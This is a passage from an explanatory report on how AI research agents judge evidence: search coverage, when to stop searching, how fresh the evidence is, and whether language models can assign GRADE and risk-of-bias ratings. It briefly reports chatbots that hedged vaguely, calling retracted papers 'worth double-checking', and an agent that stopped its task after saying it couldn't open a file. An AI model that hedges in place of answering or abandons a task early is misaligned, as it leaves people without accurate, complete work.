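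Screening results are much better. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR on 32,357 citations from five reviews. It kept 96.7% of the relevant citations, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human reviewers, and rejected irrelevant ones about as well as they did. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* reports that a GPT-4-based tool kept 99.2% of relevant citations when screening titles and abstracts.

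The 96.7% reported for otto-SR doesn't measure coverage, because the researchers didn't set out to automate finding the papers. In a further test on 12 Cochrane reviews, Cao and colleagues started with 146,276 citations and ended with 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews, but the result still suggests that people miss many studies they have already retrieved, and that an agent could improve coverage just by screening more carefully.

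Tests of research agents from 2026 show that search is still the weaker stage. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 well-cited surveys of research on language models. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers cited in those surveys. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best found 25.1%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers.

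These figures make the agents look worse than they are, because experts also cite papers for reasons other than relevance. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026), a language model rated only 51% of the references in 250 computer science papers as at least moderately relevant. People were also 2.5 times as likely as the best automated rankings to cite a direct collaborator. But even if half of the experts' citations in TaxoBench were dispensable, and the best agent had found only papers from the other half, it would still have missed about half of the papers that mattered.

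Agents find much more when they follow references from paper to paper. Sahu and colleagues built a system that does this, starting from the full text of the paper whose references it had to find. It raised the share of references found from under 20% to over 80%, but only in lists of about 10,000 papers. The top 100 papers contained 22% of the references and the top 1,000 contained 52%. An agent that read only the top 100 would therefore have had low coverage, even though its search had found most of the literature. *DeepEvidence* (2026), a biomedical agent that also follows citations, was asked to find trials missing from existing reviews and detected 90% of the gaps, compared with 10% for language models that only searched PubMed.

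A tool's average coverage can be a poor guide to the coverage of a particular report. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote database queries for 81 reviews and found 62% of the included studies on average, but 35 of the searches found every study and 18 found none. An improved version found every study in 62 reviews and none in 3. Searches by people vary too. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that Embase, Medline and Google Scholar together returned 96% of the references across many reviews, yet an individual review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its references. If an agent printed "typical coverage: 62%" on every report, the manager couldn't tell whether a particular search had found all of the relevant studies or none of them.

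### When to stop searching

Many agents stop too soon. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the best agent gave exactly the right list in 66% of tasks. Some failures came from missing obscure items, and others from continuing after the list was complete and adding wrong ones. In one task, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Gemini's research agent couldn't use the file either, but it tried other sources and got part of the answer. The agents in this test date from 2025, and current ones may persist longer.

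*Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes that an agent write down what would count as enough evidence for each step before it starts, then search until it meets those conditions. This makes it harder for the agent to lower its standards when a search goes badly, but someone still has to choose sensible conditions.

A common stopping rule is to end the search when new queries return only papers the agent has already found. This shows that the agent has exhausted what this index returns for this kind of query. The evidence of good coverage is stronger if the agent has also tried a different index, another language and the reference lists of the papers it found. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* proposed another method after a trial on four medical databases, but capture-recapture underestimates the number of missed papers when searches overlap for reasons other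 than good coverage.

The agent can also check whether the evidence it may have missed could change the grade. In the home-monitoring example, the six trials gave an estimate of 45 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients. Missing three trials of average size that found no effect would lower the estimate to 31, still above the manager's threshold of 30. Four would lower it to 28, and with seven, the conclusion would have to include the possibility of no effect. The agent can reasonably stop searching if it estimates that it missed one trial, but it should keep searching or lower the grade if it may have missed five.

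This rule doesn't work for a claim that something doesn't exist, such as "no trial has tested home monitoring in patients over 80". A single missed trial would make the claim false, so the agent should report that it found none and describe where it looked, however long it searched.

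## Freshness of the evidence

Freshness is how likely the evidence is to still describe the current situation. An agent can find every relevant source, read each one correctly and still be wrong because something, such as a statute on patient consent, has since changed.

### Four dates

The age of a piece of evidence can mean the time since the data were collected, the source was published, the page was last updated, or the agent ran its search. These events can be years apart.

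Suppose an agent searches on 3 December 2026 and finds a health-news page on home monitoring marked "Updated 20 November 2026". The article first appeared in May 2021 and describes trials that followed patients from 2014 to 2016. When an editor fixed a broken link in November, the site's software changed the date, so the page looks two weeks old even though its data are about ten years old.

The gap matters because doctors have since adopted new heart failure drugs that also keep patients out of hospital. Suppose these drugs cut readmissions under usual care from 300 to 180 per 1,000 patients. If monitoring still has a relative risk of 0.85, it now prevents 27 readmissions per 1,000, down from 45 and below the manager's threshold of 30. So the old trials can be out of date even though no new trial of monitoring has contradicted them.

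The search date matters because the manager may not read the report until months later. Some agents also store what they have read. *StaleBench* (2026) tests whether an agent retrieves the current value when it has stored both an old and a new one. An agent that reuses a stored page should give the day it fetched the page as the search date, not the day it wrote the report.

### Why age is a poor label

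How much a claim's age counts against it depends on how quickly its subject changes. A correct proof that there are infinitely many primes is as good now as it was in Euclid's time, so being two years old is no reason to doubt it. A drug's effect may stay the same for decades unless the disease or the usual treatment changes, so the same age is only a mild reason to check a claim about it. But two years is a strong reason to distrust a claim about election rules or the best score on an AI benchmark. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places change with every election cycle, and a benchmark record may last only until the next model comes out.

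The wording of a claim also affects how quickly it goes out of date. "Orrindale had revenue of $84 million in 2025" stays true unless the company restates its accounts, while "Orrindale has revenue of $84 million a year" may be wrong within months. An agent can avoid many stale claims by putting the date in the sentence. But the manager usually wants to know about the present, so they still have to judge whether the old figure is a good guide to it.

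### How guideline makers deal with age

GRADE has no domain for the age of evidence. A trial from 1985 can support a high rating if its patients and treatments still resemble today's. If they don't, the rater lowers the rating for indirectness, as with the covid-19 antibodies after omicron arrived. This works only for changes that the rater knows about, so someone also has to look for new studies.

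The traditional approach is to repeat the search on a schedule. Cochrane had a policy of updating its reviews every two years, according to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, which also cites findings that only 3% to 9% of updates changed a review's results and conclusions. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a median of 35 months between updates for 204 reviews with a pooled main result. The researchers could date the trials for 171 of these reviews, and only 60 of those had any new trials. A fixed schedule therefore wastes effort on topics with little new research and can still be too slow where new studies appear often.

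Some organisations check whether a review needs updating before they update it. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, describe how the US agency AHRQ did this for 24 reviews, using small literature searches. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* uses four labels for the result: still valid, possibly out of date, probably out of date, and out of date. A reader learns more from these labels than from a date, because they are based on a search for newer evidence.

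In a living review, the authors repeat the search at short intervals and add new studies as they appear. The World Health Organization's covid-19 treatment advice worked this way. But living reviews take a lot of work. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a review of animal studies of nerve pain that was updated with a new search three years after the original, which found 11,000 new publications to screen. Research agents could greatly reduce this work, but only if their searches find the new trials.

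### How fast reviews go out of date

The best-known measurement comes from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007), which checked 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005 for signals that they needed updating. The reviews had a median of 13 trials and 2,663 participants each. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in effect size, or new information that would affect treatment decisions, such as a newly discovered harm.

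The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). A signal appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, and 7% already had one when they were published.

If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, the median gives that rate:

rate = ln 2 / median = 0.693 / 5.5 = 0.126 per year

The share with a signal after t years is then

1 − e^(−rate × t)

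For two years the formula gives 22%, close to the observed 23%. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that every review is up to date when it comes out. Of the 93 reviews that were up to date at publication, 16 (17%) had a signal within two years, so the rate must have been lower than 0.126 at first and higher later. The median is also uncertain, and its confidence interval allows a two-year share from 17% to 26%.

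The result also depends on the starting date. Within two years of the end of their search, 11% of the reviews had a signal, compared with 23% within two years of publication. An agent that judges a review's freshness by its publication date ignores the time spent writing and publishing it after the search ended.

The rate may not apply to other subjects, or even to all of medicine. Signals came 2.7 times as fast for cardiovascular topics as for others, with an interval of 1.4 to 5.3. If the rate for other topics were 0.10 per year, the cardiovascular rate would be 0.27, and 42% of cardiovascular reviews would have a signal within two years. The manager's claim about heart failure is a cardiovascular one. Research output has also grown since 2005. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years for fields that publish a lot, which implies a two-year share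 of about 37%.

Outside medicine, even the form of the formula may be wrong. It assumes a constant rate, which suits trials because new ones can appear at any time. But an amended statute takes effect on a set day, and the old rule is fully correct until then.

A review can also have a signal without having been wrong. A tiny change in the estimate can make a result lose statistical significance, but a real medical reversal requires much stronger evidence. This is probably one reason 57% of the reviews that Shojania and colleagues studied eventually had a signal, even though so few Cochrane updates changed their conclusions.

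### Tests of AI systems on outdated evidence

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with web search. The researchers traced the failures of the two leading models and found that the main problem came after the search, when the models often had the right page but were misled by a conflicting one. Of the errors the researchers found in the test's answer key, 76% were answers that had changed since they were written.

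In a second experiment, they gave models a fixed set of pages that always included the right ones. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| Other pages in the set | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| A mix that also includes re-dated and invented pages | 43.1% |
| The same mix with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

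Outdated pages did little harm by themselves, probably because a model can choose the newest page. That fails when the newest page answers another question or has a false date. Re-dated pages were old pages with a new publication date, much like the health-news page with the fixed link. The experiment doesn't show how much harm they did on their own, because they always appeared with invented pages. But when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. The models evidently relied on the date as well as the content.

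An agent's search system can also leave out the current page before the model reads anything. *FRESCO* (2026) tests whether re-rankers, the programs that order search results, prefer a currently valid passage to an outdated one that matches the question well. In *TEMPO* (2026), an older model, Llama-3-70B, answered questions about time. It scored 77.3 out of 100 without search, lower with every search method tested, and 80.5 when given the right documents. The researchers suspect that the lower scores came from documents that misled the model by covering only part of the relevant period. Search now seems to help more than it hurts, since all 13 models in Hu and colleagues' test did better with it.

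A paper's age does not show whether it has been retracted, and copies with the original text often stay online after a journal withdraws it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted.

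Tools with web access do better, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for 8 papers, while three tools made for researchers did so for none. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked which study had reached each of 93 conclusions, all from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper. The question called for naming the paper, but more than a third of those answers didn't warn that it had been retracted. Newer models might do better, but an agent doesn't need to depend on the model, because it can look up every paper it cites in a database of retractions on the day it writes the report.

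Questions about voting rules test whether a system can find this year's version of a fact that officials publish. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to an NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web.

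The 13.9% combines old information with other mistakes, so it doesn't measure freshness. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counted outdated answers separately in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro based 20% of its answers to English questions on past election cycles, the highest share of the six models tested. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time.

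### A date, an expiry date or a trigger

An agent could show freshness with a date, with an expiry date, or with a trigger, meaning a statement of what would change the claim. For the manager's report, with some invented details, the labels might look like this:

| Claim | Date | Expiry date | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home monitoring has an important benefit | Patients followed 2014 to 2016, search on 3 December 2026 | No natural one | A much larger trial with a different result, or fewer readmissions under usual care |
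| Orrindale's latest annual revenue is $84 million | Accounts for 2025 | March 2027, when the next accounts are due | A restatement |
| The hospital needs written consent | Statute as in force on 3 December 2026 | 1 January 2027, if an amendment takes effect then | A new court ruling |

The date is the easiest label to get right, because software can copy the search date from a log and the agent can usually find the other dates in the source. But a date helps only readers who know how fast the subject changes. A hospital manager may know that accounts come out every year, but not how often trials of home monitoring appear.

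An expiry date gives the reader that knowledge, and it works well when the change has a known date. For the treatment claim, the agent would have to calculate the date. If the chance of a signal must stay below 10%, the claim would expire after about 10 months at Shojania and colleagues' overall rate, but in under 5 months at the cardiovascular rate of 0.27. The manager would see only the date, not the guess behind it. "Check again by May 2027" is more accurate wording, since nothing happens to the evidence on that day.

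An agent can turn a trigger, even a quite specific one, into a monthly search. Shojania and colleagues' criteria count a new trial as pivotal if it has at least three times as many patients as the largest earlier one, or if it appears in one of five leading medical journals. If the largest home-monitoring trial had 900 patients, the agent could watch for one with at least 2,700. But a trigger covers only changes that someone thought of, and in 2020 few people running antibody trials would have listed a variant like omicron. The trigger also needs a search date next to it, or the manager can't tell whether the event has already happened.

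An agent should state the data date and the search date for every claim that can go out of date, and add a trigger if the claim matters to a decision. It should give an expiry date only when it knows of a scheduled change. A general warning cannot replace these details. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes chatbots that, when asked whether papers had been retracted, began to call some of them "worth double-checking". Metze, one of the researchers who tested the chatbots, called this hedging useless in practice.

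## Whether language models can assign grades

A program can assign a grade by applying fixed rules to facts about the studies, such as the number of patients, or a language model can read the evidence and pick a level. Some developers already use language models this way. The prompt in *Brain AI Scientist* tells the model that it is a reviewer trained in GRADE and lists the permitted answers, but gives no rules for choosing between them.

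### Grading by rules

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that applies an adapted version of GRADE to reviews of randomized trials. It rates imprecision by the number of participants and inconsistency by I-squared. It also scores how well the reviewers conducted the review, which isn't one of GRADE's domains. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its levels matched human raters' 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44). Hartling's reviewers, who had no formal training in GRADE, agreed with each other equally well on the bronchiolitis trials.

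URSE was right 97% of the time about the number of participants, 90% about I-squared and 98% about the quality of the review, but only 73% about risk of bias. If these errors were independent and any one of them changed the grade, URSE would get 62% of grades right (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73), which is close to the real figure. Perfect risk-of-bias ratings would raise this to 86%. So risk of bias, which takes the most judgement, probably caused most of the disagreement. URSE did well on the other parts because they are mostly numbers, though I-squared and the number of participants are crude substitutes for GRADE's criteria.

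An older approach was to train neural networks on graded examples. Šuster and colleagues did this with 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. They scored the predicted grades with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). F1 was 0.5 for the four levels and 0.74 when they merged the levels into two. The networks were fairly good at predicting when reviewers had rated down for risk of bias (0.78) or imprecision (0.75). They did much worse on the other three domains (0.3 to 0.4), largely because reviewers seldom rate down for them, which left few examples to learn from. The networks' input included the reviewers' abstracts and conclusions, which don't exist yet when an agent grades a new question.

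The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) lists seven principles for it: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The group wrote rules for every domain from official GRADE sources, had GRADE experts validate them, and built a first version of the tool based on them, which it is still evaluating. It plans to add generative AI later.

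### What a person still has to specify

Rules need inputs, and many of these are choices. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, describes his group's work on a separate AI tool for Core GRADE. He lists what a reviewer must specify or check:

- the original question, with its population, intervention, comparison and outcome
- where the figure for the baseline risk comes from
- the threshold, and a minimal important difference (MID) for every outcome if the threshold is an MID
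- if the threshold is no effect, whether the estimate is so close to it that the target should become "little or no effect"
- whether to pool the studies with a fixed-effect model, which assumes one true effect, or a random-effects model, which lets it vary
- how much of the weight must come from studies at high risk of bias before the rating drops
- which subgroups to analyse, and which group should show the larger effect

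An agent working alone has to make all these choices and others like them, and they can affect the conclusion as much as the evidence does. In the home-monitoring example, changing the threshold or the baseline risk changed the conclusion, even though the trials were the same.

The manager could settle two of these points in a few minutes by giving the hospital's own readmission rate and the smallest reduction that would matter. Few managers could choose between fixed and random effects, so the agent should use a sensible default and show it next to the grade.

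In January 2026, Guyatt wrote that the AI should justify all its key decisions so that a person with a deep understanding of GRADE can check them. He considered the step from evidence to recommendations well beyond the AI of that time. Models have improved a lot since then, but even with a better model, someone still has to specify how large a benefit must be to matter to a particular reader.

### Grading a claim without its evidence

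Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, can grade a medical claim from its wording alone. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six were medical and four had extra training in reasoning. The test used 20,611 graded claims. Each model received a short claim, for example that a service benefits a certain group, and had to answer "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low".

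The median model correctly graded 22.2% of the 3,093 claims reserved for testing. Random guessing among the four levels would score 25%. The 22.2% excludes six models that gave no usable answers because they ignored the format or nearly always chose the same level. Adding two examples of each level to the prompt made no real difference (21.8%). The correlation between stated and correct grades was close to zero (−0.03).

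Tayebi Arasteh then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A weighted sum of these, fitted to the training claims, predicted the right grade 47.1% of the time. This suggests that the models contain information about evidence strength that is missing from their answers, although always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that label.

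A ranking test like the C index is more informative, because such a program can't do well on it. The readout put two claims from different levels in the right order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the activations carry some information about the grade.

Most of that information was vocabulary. A program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim ranked them correctly 79% of the time, and adding activations from any of the 22 models made its rankings less accurate. When the readout was trained on claims from two of the three grading systems, it scored 52% on the third, which is about chance. Nearly all the "very low" claims came from one database, so the readout could do well within the dataset by recognising that database's phrasing.

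The labels are another weakness. Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials, supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims. The study ranked these trials by an automated risk-of-bias score and labelled the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". The remaining labels came from two US task forces and a list of medical reversals, and the study converted them all to one scale. GRADE rates all the evidence on a question, but most of these labels describe a single trial. If five good trials supported a claim and a model answered "high", that answer could count as a mistake.

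A human expert might not have done much better, since nobody can tell from a claim like "this drug lowers blood pressure" how many patients were in the trial. The study also didn't test closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Tayebi Arasteh accepts that other prompts or extra training might produce better grades. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a strong model would grade claims just after reading the underlying studies.

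It is still a good reason for an agent not to grade its finished report without the sources. Without them, the agent would be grading its own prose, and rewording a claim more cautiously could change the grade even though the evidence was the same.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the activations, or a text classifier that takes as little compute, to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. The median flag was right 70.6% of the time, slightly less often than flagging every claim would have been, since 73% of the test claims were weak. The flag ranked a weak claim above a stronger one 69% of the time, which might help someone decide what to check first, but it would probably need retraining for each new kind of source.

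### Giving the model the studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60.4% of the time.

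The models in Polzak and colleagues' study had to judge whether the evidence was good enough for a conclusion, which is similar to assigning a grade. They did worst when the reviewers had answered "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a definite answer. They also agreed with the reviewers less often when the reviewers' GRADE rating was lower. Prompting them to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem. The paper concludes that models lack scepticism towards weak studies.

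Some of the researchers' evidence for this is circular. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. But the researchers had used DeepSeek V3 to decide which answer each study pointed to. If it misread a study, the study counted as pointing to a different answer, and the model was then likely to get the overall question wrong too.

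The models also had less information than the reviewers. They had the full text of at most 114 of the 329 articles and only abstracts for the others, and abstracts often leave out the details that reveal a badly run trial. Missing information may therefore explain part of the models' apparent gullibility. An agent that reads only abstracts because the papers are behind paywalls lacks the same details, so it should not rate risk of bias from abstracts.

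Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten newer systems, including GPT-5.6 and OpenEvidence, on 1,536 items in Chinese. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria and linked each medical claim in them to a source passage. All ten systems correctly answered at least 97% of the questions about guideline recommendations. They did much worse when they received a real laboratory report and had to identify the clinical problem themselves. They earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 16.5% for stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it.

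That last figure may understate the models' ability, since an answer could give sensible advice and still lose points for not naming a source. Scores also rose when Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for longer answers. Still, a model that can recite a guideline won't necessarily mention it when it is relevant. An agent should therefore retrieve the evidence for each claim before grading it, rather than rely on the model's recall.

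### Why the risk-of-bias studies disagree

Many tests cover only GRADE's first domain, risk of bias, but they are closer to real grading because the model reads the trial report. Most use Cochrane's RoB 2 tool, in which the rater answers questions about five sources of bias, such as patients dropping out, and reaches an overall rating of "low", "some concerns" or "high".

The results look contradictory. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) found that four models hardly agreed with published human ratings. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) found substantial agreement for GPT-5. For *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had a new human panel rate the same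 trials as the model and the original reviewers. The table gives kappas for the overall rating.

| Study | Model | Trials | Model and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four, including OpenAI's o3 | 100, from six meta-analyses | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.20, from earlier research |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50, from 50 meta-analyses | 0.23 (new panel), 0.14 (original reviewers) | 0.36 |
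| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97, from one Cochrane review | 0.78 | One consensus rating only |

Most of the gap must come from how the researchers ran the tests, even though GPT-5 is a better model than o3. Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which is much older and weaker than o3, and it reached 0.42, far better than o3 did in the other two studies.

The studies probably differ most in whose ratings they used. All 97 trials in Liang's study came from one review, whose authors presumably applied RoB 2 in much the same way to each trial. The other two studies took ratings from many teams, each with its own habits. In Gandhi's study, agreement was 0.56 among members of the new panel before discussion, but only 0.36 between the panel and the original reviewers.

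The studies also used different prompts and statistics. Liang and colleagues made the models answer each of the tool's questions in a fixed format, while Nyrhi and colleagues adapted an existing prompt and used the public chat websites. Nyrhi's kappa, unlike those in the other two studies, gives no credit for near misses. GPT-5 may also have been trained on the ratings it had to reproduce, since Cochrane published that review in 2023.

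GPT-5's lead over GPT-3.5 on the same trials is a fairer sign of progress, but almost all of it was in the overall rating. The two models were close on the five sources of bias, for example 0.70 and 0.69 for randomization and 0.31 and 0.28 for how the trials measured outcomes. GPT-5 may mainly have been better at combining the five ratings into an overall one, which a program can do by rule.

The models in the first two studies were also stricter than people. In Gandhi's sample, o3 rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the original reviewers. Missing documents could be part of the reason. Raters using RoB 2 have to judge whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to report, and Nyrhi's models failed to fetch public trial protocols even when they had found the registration number. But when Nyrhi and colleagues used the human answer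 for that part, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05. A strict rater isn't necessarily wrong, but an agent this strict would rate down a lot of evidence that human reviewers accept.

*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found overall agreement well above that of some pairs of human reviewers in earlier studies, but clearly below that of the best pairs, who agreed about 80% of the time.

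Agreement tends to be higher when the questions are simpler. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool that junior reviewers can apply. The models' agreement with the consensus of three medical students ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, and the students' agreement with each other had been 0.49. However, the test had only nine trials, and the models' scores are on a version of Gwet's statistic that tends to be higher than kappa. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model appraised systematic reviews with a checklist of yes-or-no items and reached a kappa above 0.60 on every item.

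*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared checklist ratings by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human ratings of 1,423 studies. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, depending on the model and the part of the checklist. It was generally lowest for how the studies chose participants, analysed data and showed that their measurements were valid. The models rated validity more leniently than people did, so language models aren't always stricter than human raters.

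Models and experts sometimes disagree because a checklist is poorly worded. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a 21-item reporting checklist and looked at where they differed from experts. Vague items and items of the form "if so, did they also" caused the most disagreement. The researchers split or reworded these items so that each covered one thing a reader could find in the text, and agreement rose. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because at least some of the human ratings were based on the old wording. Developers could use the same method to find unclear rules in a grading guide before anyone relies on it.

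Summaries of this research can be more positive than the findings. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) examined 118 papers with a purely positive overall view of language models in systematic reviewing. Of these, 52% also reported that the system was not reliable enough or did not perform well enough for its intended use.

### Which human rating to score against

A model's measured accuracy depends on which human ratings the researchers treat as correct. In Gandhi's study, o3 gave the same overall rating as the new panel for 46% of trials and the same rating as the original reviewers for 36%. The two human teams agreed on 54%, so the new panel would be wrong on almost half the trials if the original ratings were treated as correct.

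One solution is to test whether the model agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other. Zhao and colleagues did something like this for the program that scored their benchmark. Its kappa with the majority vote of three physicians was 0.86. Each physician was also compared with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, and these kappas averaged 0.81. The physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly (kappas of 0.48 to 0.69). Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the program's higher scores on the evidence criteria as an advantage, because the right answers there were often ambiguous.

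With three raters, it is also possible to estimate how good each one is without assuming that any of them is right. If their errors are independent and their kappas behave like correlations, then

panel's correlation with the truth = √(panel–model × panel–original / model–original)

This gives √(0.23 × 0.36 / 0.14), or about 0.77, for Gandhi's overall ratings. The same method gives 0.47 for the original reviewers and 0.30 for o3. These numbers are very rough, because the confidence intervals from 50 trials are wide. The panel's members also wrote the study that prompted the model, so the panel and o3 may apply the rules similarly, which would raise both their estimates. Even so, the estimates are consistent with o3 being worse than either human team at the overall rating. The median kappa across domains is more favorable to o3, at 0.33 between o3 and the panel and 0.28 between the two human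 teams.

For GRADE, it would help to sort disagreements by cause before scoring any rater. If two raters used different thresholds, a researcher can set one threshold and ask them again. If they disagree about whether a trial blinded its patients, the researcher can look it up. The remaining disagreements are about judgement, and for those it makes more sense to check whether the model's grade falls within the range of competent human grades than whether it matches a particular one.

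Agreement with people may also be the wrong goal. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test, human grades were only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimates would remain stable. A model could often disagree with human raters and still predict better than they do. Running the same kind of test on models would show whether any predict stability better than people do.

### Whether an agent should grade its own claims

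A correct rating can have a poor justification. Liang and colleagues checked the explanations behind the models' risk-of-bias answers by searching each trial report for relevant passages and asking GPT-5 whether those passages supported the answer. With the ratings merged into two categories, GPT-5's overall rating was right for every trial, but the passages supported only about 64% of its answers.

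The true rate of support is probably higher, because the judge saw only the five best-matching passages and the rate rose as the researchers supplied more passages. A correct answer of "no information" may also lack a supporting passage. But a reader who relies on the reasons for a grade needs those reasons to be true, and agreement scores don't measure whether they are.

GPT-5 was judging its own answers here as well as the other models'. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own much, since support was between 60% and 65% for all three models. The results did depend on the judge. GPT-3.5 found less support than GPT-5 on most topics, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' second judge was more lenient than their first. A label such as "checked by AI" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the judge and the material the judge was given.

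The main risk of self-grading is that one mistake can affect both the claim and its grade. Suppose the agent misreads a trial of blood pressure as a trial of readmissions and writes this in its notes. If it later grades the claim from those notes, the evidence will look direct. A separate session that receives only the claim and the original paper has a good chance of noticing the error. It should not see the first agent's notes or confidence, which could lead it to the same conclusion.

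Using a different model for the second session should help further, although two models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Repeating the grading with the same model helps less. When Nyrhi and colleagues ran each model twice on the same trials, agreement between its two sets of RoB 2 ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52. Running a model five times and using the most common grade would make the result more consistent, but a model that is too strict would probably be too strict all five times. Repeats are more useful for identifying grades that change from run to run, which a person should check.

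Some agents may state a confidence such as "90%" instead of a grade. If only 150 out of 200 claims marked "90%" are right, the developer can have the agent print "75%" for such claims in future. As with grades, one correction can't be right for every kind of claim. Suppose the 200 included 100 company facts, 95 of them right, and 100 treatment claims, 55 of them right. Then 75% would be much too low for the company facts and much too high for the treatment claims.

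On present evidence, dividing the work between a person, a program and a model seems best. For the home-monitoring claim, the manager would set the threshold of 30 fewer readmissions, and a program would check whether the confidence interval crosses it. A separate model would answer narrow questions, such as whether the doctors who decided on readmission knew which patients had a monitor, and quote the sentence in each trial report that supports its answer. The manager could then check six quotations in a few minutes, which is much easier than judging whether "low" is the right grade.

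## Spurious precision in evidence labels

A developer may want to merge an agent's ratings of a claim's source reliability, coverage and freshness into one number, so that the manager can sort 200 claims in a second. The risk is spurious precision, where a label draws finer distinctions than the judgement behind it can support. Labelling a claim "83%" implies that the agent could distinguish it from a claim that deserves 82%, which hardly any agent could do.

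### Two claims with the same score

Suppose an agent rates each claim from 1 to 5 for reliability, coverage and freshness. Claim A, from a recent trade-news story, gets 3, 4 and 5. Claim B, based on good but old trials found by a thorough search, gets 5, 5 and 2. Both add up to 12 out of 15, so the agent prints 80% beside each. The manager should look for a better source for A and check whether hospital care has changed since the trials behind B, but the identical scores don't show that the two claims need different checks.

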